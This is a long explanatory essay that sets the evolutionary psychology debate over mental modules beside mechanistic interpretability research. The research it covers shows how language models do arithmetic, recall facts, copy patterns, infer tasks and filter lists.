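In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) proposed that people have a specialised procedure for social contracts, in which someone must give something up or meet a requirement to get a benefit. The procedure searches for cheats, people who took the benefit without doing either. The main rival explanation was that people are familiar with the violations. They have met or heard of underage drinkers, so an example comes easily to mind.

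To separate the two, Cosmides wrote stories about imaginary cultures with rules that nobody could have seen before. One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit and a man needed the tattoo to get it. In another, men with and without tattoos lived in different places and perhaps just ate what grew nearby. People looked for violations of the same rule in both stories, but the rule was a contract only in the first.

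Cosmides then switched the order of the contract to read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." A cheat is still a man without a tattoo who eats the root. But testing the rule logically now means checking the other two cards, the man with a tattoo and the man who doesn't eat the root. The switched version shows whether contracts improve people's logic or make them look for cheats.

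Each of the four experiments had 24 Harvard undergraduates. In the table, the first figure comes from an experiment where the contract was a social law, and the second from one where it was a private deal between two people. The figures for descriptive rules come from the experiments with standard contracts.

| Rule | Chose the logically correct cards | Chose the cards that expose a cheat |
|---|---|---|
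| Unfamiliar contract, standard order | 75% and 71% | The same two cards |
| Unfamiliar contract, switched order | 4% and 0% | 67% and 75% |
| Unfamiliar descriptive rule | 21% and 25% | Not applicable |
| Familiar descriptive rule | 46% and 38% | Not applicable |

These results count against the familiarity theory, because people did better on unfamiliar contracts than on familiar descriptive rules. The results for the switched contracts are even more striking, because almost nobody chose that pair of cards for any other rule, and people who merely became more logical when they thought about contracts would have chosen the opposite pair.

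Cosmides acknowledged that the experiments didn't test where the procedure came from, and relied on wider evolutionary arguments to claim that it evolved. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed that people learn general schemas for permission from experience. In their study, 61% of people solved a problem about permission with no particular subject, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides argued that the comparison was unfair, partly because the permission problem stated its rule twice, and ran further experiments that favoured the contract theory.

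Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a different explanation in 1995, based on relevance theory, which holds that listeners follow the implications that come to mind most easily and stop when they have found enough to make the remark worthwhile. "If D, then 3" makes people think of a D with a 3. A contract makes them think of someone who takes the benefit without doing what the contract requires, because that case matters and they already have the concept of a cheat. Sperber, Cara and Girotto also got many more correct answers on rules that had nothing to do with social exchange, by making violations important and easy to imagine. A theory like this can also explain the switched contracts if people rely more on the story than on the order of the words to understand the rule.

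Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) defended the view that people have separate, specialised systems for social contracts and for managing hazards. They argued that general principles of relevance aren't enough, because people need specialised ways of representing an exchange or a danger to interpret the rule. This seems a reasonable reply, but people might learn this specialised knowledge and apply it with general reasoning. Nearly all the evidence also comes from variations on one puzzle, which is a narrow basis for a claim about how the mind is built.

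### The same effect without an evolved module

Language models have no evolved module for catching cheats, yet they show content effects too. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave several models and human volunteers newly written versions of Wason's task, along with two other kinds of logic problem. Realistic rules were easier than arbitrary ones for people and for every model, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. The volunteers did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15% beat chance, and only on realistic rules.

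The pattern persists in newer models. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 80 rules about what people must or must not do and 80 arbitrary descriptive rules. All nine did better on the first kind, by 5 to 45 percentage points. With no examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b got every obligation or prohibition right but only 70% of the descriptive rules. Many of the obligations and prohibitions aren't exchanges, in which someone must meet a requirement to receive a benefit. For example, "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" is a precaution, so the effect in models extends beyond detecting cheats.

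Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for content effects in language models. Models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text. Alternatively, both people and models may learn to rely on content because most of what they encounter is believable, so content is usually a good guide. The researchers take their results as a sign that content effects could have a more general explanation than an evolved mechanism for social reasoning.

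This weakens the inference from a content effect to an evolved module, but it doesn't refute the theory about humans. If people do have a cheat-detecting module, their writing will reflect it, and a model that predicts their writing will pick up the pattern. Switched contracts would be a better test than realistic rules. A model that chose the cards that would expose a cheat in a switched contract would have learned something much closer to what Cosmides found in people, though still from human text.

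There is a further reason not to infer separate mechanisms from content effects. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside models for the cause of a content effect in syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false conclusion, such as "Some dogs are cats."

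Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction in the model's activations for "this argument is valid" and another for "this statement is true". The two were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for two unrelated judgments was between -0.17 and 0.17. Adding the truth direction could change whether the model judged an argument valid, and models in which the validity and truth directions were more alike had larger content effects.

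So this content effect seems to arise because the model doesn't keep two judgments separate, which is nearly the opposite of having a module for each. It is also a good example of the interference Cosmides and Tooby expected from general mechanisms. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the two directions stayed about as close, but the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.35 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 means belief alone decides the answer.

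### Getting each problem to the right module

Fodor raised an objection known as the input problem. If every mechanism is specialised, some part of the mind has to examine each new problem and send it to the right mechanism. That part must be able to handle every kind of problem, so it can't be specialised itself.

H. Clark Barrett, one of the evolutionary psychologists, replied by comparing modules to enzymes. An enzyme drifts among thousands of kinds of molecules in a cell and acts on those that fit it, so nothing has to deliver the right ones. Similarly, perception could put its results in a shared space, and each module could act on whatever matched its template. Carruthers also came to use a similar idea, a global workspace that makes information available to many systems at once.

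A transformer works much as Barrett describes, with the residual stream as the shared space, so no separate part has to send each input to the right mechanism. Chemla and Nefdt's imaginary model, however, relies on a switch, as do the many large models that choose MLP blocks for each token. Fodor would be right that such a switch handles every subject, but it does only one simple job, so the rest of the model could still consist of specialised mechanisms. The input problem rules out a mind in which every part is specialised, but most people are arguing about a more interesting thesis.

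A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that people routinely combine ideas from different subjects, and a module for one subject can't do that alone. Carruthers therefore proposed that language combines them. Written reasoning in language models looks a little like his proposal, since it puts intermediate results into sentences that every later step can use. Content effects shrink when models reason in writing, which fits this idea but would also fit the simpler explanation that writing gives the model more computation before it answers.

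### One reasoner with a large library

Samuels proposed an alternative, the library model, in which the mind has many stores of information, each about one subject and mostly innate, but reasons with all of them using general procedures rather than specialised processors. People would then reason well about contracts because they have a rich store of knowledge about them. Samuels also doubts that a large set of specialised devices would solve survival problems any better than a few general devices with a library of specialised programs. If he is right, the argument that specialised devices outperform general ones fails even for humans.

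Carruthers accepts that modules may contain their own information, but he also assumes that each has its own processor, because the argument about the amount of computation a mind needs seems to require it. Samuels found a serious gap in that argument, so the assumption is weakly supported.

The library model fits language models fairly well if the information doesn't have to be innate. A model with limited weights can save many of them by learning a procedure once and applying it to thousands of stored facts. In the Dallas example, the step that goes from any given state to its capital looks like such a procedure. But procedures and information are harder to tell apart in a network than in a library, because the same kind of weights hold both. Researchers would have to separate them by experiment. Damage to a procedure should affect every subject that uses it, while damage to a store of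 information should affect only one.

### Damage, and parts with several jobs

Evidence from brain damage supports reasoning modules less than their defenders hoped. Some researchers suggest that people can lose the ability to reason about social exchange while keeping the rest of their reasoning. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that these losses come with other social difficulties, so the damaged mechanism may be broader than a cheat detector. Carruthers cites autism as a selective difficulty in understanding other minds, but autism often also involves differences in sensory processing, planning and self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that little evidence of this kind supports modules in high-level thought.

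Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed a more general challenge called neural reuse, which holds that most brain regions of any size take part in many different tasks. The fusiform face area responds to cars and birds as well as faces, and Broca's area, once thought to be dedicated to producing speech, also helps recognise and sequence actions. Neural reuse is the earlier, human version of the reuse view of language models. If the same regions serve speech and movement, it is hard to see how the mind could have a separate organ for each.

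Ritchie and Carruthers (2010), in *Massive modularity is consistent with most forms of neural reuse*, reply that whether reuse contradicts massive modularity depends on how one states each thesis. Carruthers allows modules to share parts, and they argue that the brain data support only forms of reuse compatible with such modules. They accept that a stronger version of reuse, which they think Anderson favours, would contradict massive modularity. Stanley and De Brigard (2016), in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, likewise argue that reuse is compatible with specialised subsystems, which researchers can identify by finding groups of brain regions that work together.

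The reply is fair, but it makes massive modularity much harder to distinguish from its rivals. For example, people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which looks like evidence for a general mechanism. A modularist can say that people's modules share parts, and that some people have better parts. The same explanation would fit almost any overlap between mechanisms in a language model, where we should expect shared parts because separate copies use up weights.

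Unlike a pure reuse view, massive modularity with shared parts predicts that the right damage can remove one ability and leave the others intact. Each module must have something of its own for this to be possible, either a few dedicated parts or its own connections between shared ones. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a language model has modules just from whether its mechanisms for two tasks overlap or differ. They must also test whether disabling what is unique to a task removes the ability to do that task and no other.

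## Arithmetic and fact recall: evidence for many narrow mechanisms

Researchers looking for narrow mechanisms in language models have often studied arithmetic, because every problem has one right answer and they can easily describe exactly which problems a neuron responds to. A model might memorise every sum, learn one procedure that works for any two numbers, or learn many partial rules that give the right answer only when combined.

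Research groups have found language models doing arithmetic in what look like very different ways: with a collection of simple rules, a set of turning dials, or a pair of parallel paths. The sum 36 + 59 can illustrate all three.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. To find the circuit, they patched one attention head or MLP block at a time, replacing its output on one problem (such as 226 − 68) with its output on another (21 + 17). Then they measured how far this moved the model from the first problem's answer towards the second's.

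Most of the MLP blocks mattered, but very few attention heads did, and six were enough for addition. The model uses three of these for all four operations, and each copies one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, the MLP blocks at that position produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the model kept 96% of its full performance.

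Within those later blocks, about 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) did nearly all the arithmetic. Most of them responded to simple patterns, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics and sort into five types.

| Type of heuristic | The neuron is active when | A rule of this type that fits 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer falls within an interval | The answer is between 90 and 100 |
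| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The answer is odd |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits in certain places | The answer ends in 5 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | None |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | None |

Neurons that respond to a pattern in the answer usually raise the scores of all the answers that fit it. Those that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later neurons instead. Leaving out some rescaling, the neurons' total contribution to the score of a possible answer r is

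score(r) = Σ h(n) × s(n, r)

where h(n) is how active neuron n is, and s(n, r) is how much its output favours r. Suppose the three rules in the table each add one point to every answer that fits. Then 95 gets three points, 85 and 97 get two each, and 94 gets one. No single rule picks out 95, but it wins on the total.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. This is a little weaker as evidence than it sounds, because their list of possible heuristics was long and a neuron counted as a match if 60% of its strongest problems fitted the heuristic. The ablations are better evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it fits by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when they disabled 25 neurons per layer, chosen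 because their heuristics fitted the problem. This was true at every stage of training they tested, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

### Turning a set of dials

The heuristics account does not explain how a neuron can be active whenever the answer ends in 5. The model must already have done some of the addition, since 36 + 59 and 21 + 74 both equal 95 but have no digits in common. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose an explanation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, which studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99.

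Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these models represent a number a by its size and by its position on several circles. For a circle with period T, the angle is 360° × a/T, so numbers that differ by T land on the same point. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they call the structure a generalised helix. Describing it takes only nine numbers, one for size plus a sine and a cosine for each of the four circles.

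To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle, like turning the hand of a clock.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less any full turns | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

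The circle with period 100 would be enough on its own only if it were very precise, because 95 and 96 are just 3.6 degrees apart on it and a small error would give the wrong answer. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, and on opposite sides of the one with period 2.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to check that the models use this structure. In GPT-J, they replaced the internal representation of a number with the nine-number version. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the original representation and 3.1 for a version built from powers of the number. They also found that attention heads in roughly layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position, MLP blocks in roughly layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

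They couldn't isolate the rotation itself. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they only showed the step's inputs and outputs. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other two models, and they accept that rotation may be one method among several.

### Do these accounts conflict?

They conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could describe the input to important neurons fairly well with waves such as

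cos(2π(t − d)/T)

where t is one of the numbers or their sum. With T = 10 and d = 5, and t as the sum, this is largest when the answer ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify that neuron as a digit-pattern heuristic. So the heuristics describe what individual neurons respond to, and the helix describes the representation they read from and write to. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were at least partly describing the same mechanism.

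Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the two accounts directly. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Disabling them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer's MLP block cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct angle on that circle. Disabling just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as the clock account predicts.

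Researchers still disagree about what to call this. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models have no single coherent algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that they have one for addition. The groups of neurons somewhat support Kantamneni and Tegmark's view, because the groups' outputs fit together too neatly for a collection of unrelated rules. But Feucht and colleagues looked closely at only one layer of one model, and nobody has shown that the outputs fit together as neatly for multiplication or division.

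The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku are harder to classify. One path estimates the rough size of a sum, and the other finds its last digit. For the last digit, Claude seems to use something like a table of one-digit sums, with a separate entry for pairs such as 6 and 9, rather than one procedure that works for all digits.

Claude may really use a different method, or the tracing technique, which looks for separate features, may have split up a smooth operation. Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms it sees may be artefacts of its tools.

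Models probably differ in how they represent numbers, partly because they split numbers into tokens differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, the models developed circular representations. When it took one, several strategies worked, and the representation that appeared depended on the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights during training).

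A model that writes one digit at a time has an extra problem with 36 + 59, because it has to write the 9 before it gets to the 5. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They found that the model represents the total of the current column along with a continuous estimate of what the columns to its right will contribute. In 36 + 59, the tens add up to 8 and the units to 15, or 1.5 tens, so the carry is 1 and the tens digit is 9.

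According to Wen and colleagues, the model tends to make mistakes when this estimate is close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.99, a little noise can push the estimate past 1, making the digit one too high. A model that estimates the carry could easily make this error, whereas someone following the schoolbook method would be unlikely to.

### Addition where nobody wrote a sum

Evidence suggests that a model can use the same addition neurons for equations, calendars and bibliographies, so a narrow mechanism can serve many kinds of text.

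For example, the Claude feature for a 6 and a 9 helps the model predict the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. Features like these also supply intermediate results. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features detect the multiplication still to come, and the model answers 27.

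Feucht and colleagues found something similar with calendars. Asked what month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Nearly all the neurons that matter for this calculation are among the 28 it uses for ordinary sums, and the same is true for weekdays and hours. When the researchers patched the internal result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the expected number, such as 14, over 60% of the time (counting answers exactly 100 too high), and never with a month.

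The model arranges the months in a circle, and earlier work suggested that models use such circles for calendar arithmetic. Surprisingly, this model instead adds in base 10 and returns to the circular arrangement several layers later.

The model sometimes adds correctly but converts the sum to the wrong month. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed that it had still computed the right sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. So its addition works across subjects, but its conversion of large sums into months is much less reliable.

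Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared how three Llama models handle arithmetic written as equations, word problems and Python code. Disabling a small set of neurons in the later layers seriously hurt performance in all three formats, while disabling an equal number of random neurons had little effect. They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

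Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons were activated, not from different circuits. That goes a little too far, because the copied activations come from late in the computation, when the model already has the right answer. Copying them may have just transferred that answer. The experiment is good evidence that different formats use the same neurons to produce an answer, but weaker evidence about why the original attempt failed.

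The four arithmetic operations also share neurons. Nikankin and colleagues compared the important neurons for pairs of operations using Jaccard overlap, which is the number important to both operations divided by the number important to either. The overlap averaged 54%. So each arithmetic neuron computes something narrow, but the model uses many of them for more than one operation. This fits the reuse view better than a version of the narrow view in which each kind of task has its own mechanism.

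### Recalling a fact

Unlike the answer to a sum, a fact usually can't be worked out from other facts. Nothing else about Texas implies that its capital is Austin, so any system that knows this has to store it somehow. All four views therefore predict that a model stores a great many separate associations, so it is more informative to ask whether each association also needs its own method of retrieval.

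Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found a common routine for recalling facts across different subjects and relations. Given the text "The Colosseum is in the country of", early MLP blocks add many facts about the Colosseum to the residual stream at the end of its name, whether or not the text will need them. Information about the relation, in this case "country", moves to the last position in the text. Attention heads in later layers then use this information to extract "Italy" from the facts about the Colosseum.

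*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the last step is messier. Some heads respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related answers, such as Rome and Italy, whatever the question. Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Italy scores highest because both kinds of head raise its score. The model recalls the fact by adding up partial contributions, much as it does with 36 + 59.

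This resembles Samuels's library model, in which general procedures work on separate stores of information, but the procedures and the information aren't fully separate here. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that the heads that extract attributes often store subject-attribute associations in their own weights. The routine is also less general than a single procedure, since different heads handle different relations.

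Both studies used small models that are now several years old. Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2025 supports the general outline and adds another shared part. Anthropic found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and things suppress this circuit and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features, but when the researchers switched them on, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

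The same features seem to respond to many names, so the model doesn't need a separate check for each familiar person. If a name activates these features but the model has little other information about the person, it may make up an answer instead of declining to give one.

### Is the whole model a bag of heuristics?

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to other kinds of reasoning. Some people go much further and describe a whole language model as a fuzzy lookup table, with a huge number of shallow patterns that each contribute a little when the text resembles the training data.

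One argument for many narrow mechanisms is that gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce the error on particular examples, which might favour many local fixes. Natural selection, by contrast, judges a mutation by its effects over a whole lifetime, so it can favour an ability that helps in many situations. But gradient descent also combines the effects of many examples, so equations, dates and citations all reinforce a mechanism that helps with each of them. The addition neurons in Llama are what we would expect if this shared reinforcement were often strong enough.

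Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a related dispute about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks these models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his account, the written steps help by making the model more likely to produce a useful pattern from its training. In 2025, his group replaced correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse.

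Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, found that reasoning models can do very well on visual puzzles with surface-level shortcuts. She worries that a system that reaches correct answers this way will be hard to trust, especially where nobody can easily check the answer.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses this kind of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that a well-known negative result from Apple came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He also thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their abilities because of how they work. An OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

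Bubeck is right that this shows such models can do difficult work, and Kambhampati doesn't dispute it. Bubeck also cites the model's written reasoning as evidence that it reasons as a human would, but this evidence is much weaker because written steps needn't match the computation behind them. Kambhampati's evidence also concerns only the text a model writes, so it can't show whether the mechanisms that produce the text are many and narrow or few and general.

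The debate often conflates a claim about mechanism with a claim about ability. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a claim about ability, that a model can do a task if and only if its training data includes similar enough tasks. One way to test this is to change the rules of chess slightly and see whether the model copes worse than a person would. The bag-of-heuristics claim is about mechanism, and it could be true even of a model that coped very well. In March 2023, *Against LLM Reductionism* objected that calling models "just" lookup tables assumes without argument that they can't handle anything new.

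Schoolbook addition shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. It relies on a table of a hundred one-digit sums, each a narrow rule that covers only one case. Yet a child who knows the table can add numbers of any length with one general procedure, adding column by column and carrying. Finding a table inside a model therefore doesn't show how general the mechanism that uses it is.

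## Copying, task inference and shared concepts: evidence for general mechanisms

Attention heads carry out the best-supported general procedures in language models, which are copying, comparing and selecting whatever the text contains. Some heads only continue a repeated phrase, while others help the model infer from a few examples which task the user wants done.

### Continuing a repeated pattern

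The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times. When a model reads "Mrs" again, it can guess "Dursley" by copying what came next before, even if it has never met the name. Two attention heads in different layers do this together. A previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each position, so the stream at "Dursley" now shows that it followed "Mrs". In a later layer, an induction head at the new "Mrs" finds the position with that record and raises the score of the token there. For any tokens A and B, the pair of heads follows the rule

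[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which subject knowledge can't help predict. They also followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower each one's loss (−log p of the correct token) was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start.

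Induction heads formed during the same jump. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads, didn't form induction heads and improved little. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too. In small models without MLP blocks, disabling the induction heads removed almost all the benefit the models got from longer text.

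The mechanism is general partly because it ignores meaning, but this also causes errors. After models acquired induction heads, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the same paragraph, because they predicted "Dursley" instead.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most of what large models learn from a prompt. That would have been strong evidence for the general view, since a single mechanism would explain how models pick up new tasks. But they did not run ablations on their largest models, and later experiments suggest that other heads account for most of this learning.

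### Carrying a task from one prompt to another

If a prompt lists "hot, cold; tall, short; early", most models will continue with "late" without being told to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model that represents the task itself.

They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts. If the correct answer became more likely, that head must have carried information about the task. In GPT-J, they chose the ten heads, out of 448, that had the largest effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs:

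v(t) = Σ ā(h, t)

where ā(h, t) is the average output of head h on prompts for that task. Adding this one vector to the residual stream, about a third of the way through the layers, was often enough to make the model do the task.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
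| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, examples with shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities, French translation and past tenses. They cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 1.5% of completions without the vector and 55.2% with it.

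The same few heads therefore convey which task to perform, even when the tasks are very different, but they don't perform it. Adding the vector in the late layers has much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the layers that follow. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program. All their results are consistent with a model that has many narrow procedures and one shared way of calling them. At least one such procedure seems to have its own heads, since *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads in a variety of models that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south".

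In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When they took the top 2% of heads by score for each kind, the two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. However, heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so disabling one kind could partly disable the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled each kind while sparing the top heads of the other.

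In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads then hurt learning from examples about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads hurt it a lot. Induction heads usually mattered more on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, though their lead shrank in larger models. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for two different abilities, which depend most on different heads.

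The two kinds of head may still have a common origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism, but they haven't tested this directly.

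### Treating words as variables

Function vectors show that a model represents a task, but not how it works out the task from examples. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues traced how Llama3-70B does this for a very simple kind of rule. Each prompt gave two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as "cup tree cup, lamp road lamp, fish door". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "fish". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "door". The words were random, so the model couldn't use associations between them, yet it got 95% right.

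Yang and colleagues found three steps, each with its own set of heads:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the two before it. They represent the second "cup" mainly as "A", the role it plays in the pattern.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples, which both ended in A, to predict that A comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it.

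To check that the heads represented roles, the researchers used pairs of examples such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". Both end in "cup", which plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Patching the heads' output from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the opposite rule, which the word "cup" couldn't explain. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. With the least important heads from the same layers, the researchers had to disable almost every head in the model to do as much damage.

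The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Heads' scores for symbolic induction and for producing function vectors had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.13 for symbolic and ordinary induction. This favours the general view, because two research groups using different tasks seem to have found the same mechanism. It also suggests that a function vector arises when the model compares the roles of the words in the examples and predicts which role comes next.

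The variables aren't perfectly abstract, though, because the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, as on Wason's card task.

Models seem to learn such variables when narrower methods stop working. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models on the same two rules, then replaced the internal representation of A with that of B and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. The model almost never switched after training on 200 different examples, but always switched after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models that had learned two rules switched 5% of the time, and models that had learned ten switched 95% of the time.

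In another experiment, each token always played the same role during training. The models scored almost perfectly on similar prompts, but the intervention had almost no effect, because they could answer by remembering which tokens belonged in which role. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens did badly when Li and Webb reversed the roles, while models with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. So the same design can learn a narrow method or a general one, depending partly on how varied its training data is. Even a plain network with no attention learned to represent the roles.

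Large language models train on far more varied text than this, which is a reason to expect them to have general mechanisms. But Li and Webb's models reproduced only the abstraction heads. To apply the rule, the models gradually rotated the representations of the two possible answers until the right one was in the position that determines the output. Two models can therefore share a general step and still finish the task differently.

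### Selecting from a list

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, 2025) found a mechanism in Llama-70B that resembles the filter function in many programming languages, which takes a list and a condition and returns the items that meet the condition. When a prompt gives a list and then asks for the fruit, a filter head's query at the end of the prompt represents the condition "is this a fruit?", and its key at each item represents what that item is. The fruit's key matches the query best, so the head attends most to the fruit.

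To test this, Sharma and colleagues took the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The model picked the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. They then tested the same heads on other kinds of conditions.

| What the condition is about | How often the model picked the item that fitted the inserted condition |
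|---|---|
| The kind of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| The country a landmark is in | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| What a word rhymes with | 4% |

The inserted condition also worked across languages and list formats, and it still worked about 80% of the time when the list had seven wrong items. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model look for either, which worked 65% of the time. Disabling the 79 filter heads for this task, fewer than 2% of all heads, cut accuracy to 22.5% on questions the model had been getting right, compared with 99.6% when the researchers disabled 79 random heads.

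The failure on rhymes shows that a filter head can only select by what the items' keys represent, which seems to be mostly meaning. The middling results for landmarks and nationalities may have a similar cause, because both rose by about ten points when the prompt first led the model to recall the relevant facts. The heads also matter much less for some closely related tasks. Disabling the heads that the same search found for counting the matching items left accuracy at about 90%, and disabling those it found for checking whether any items matched left accuracy at about 99%.

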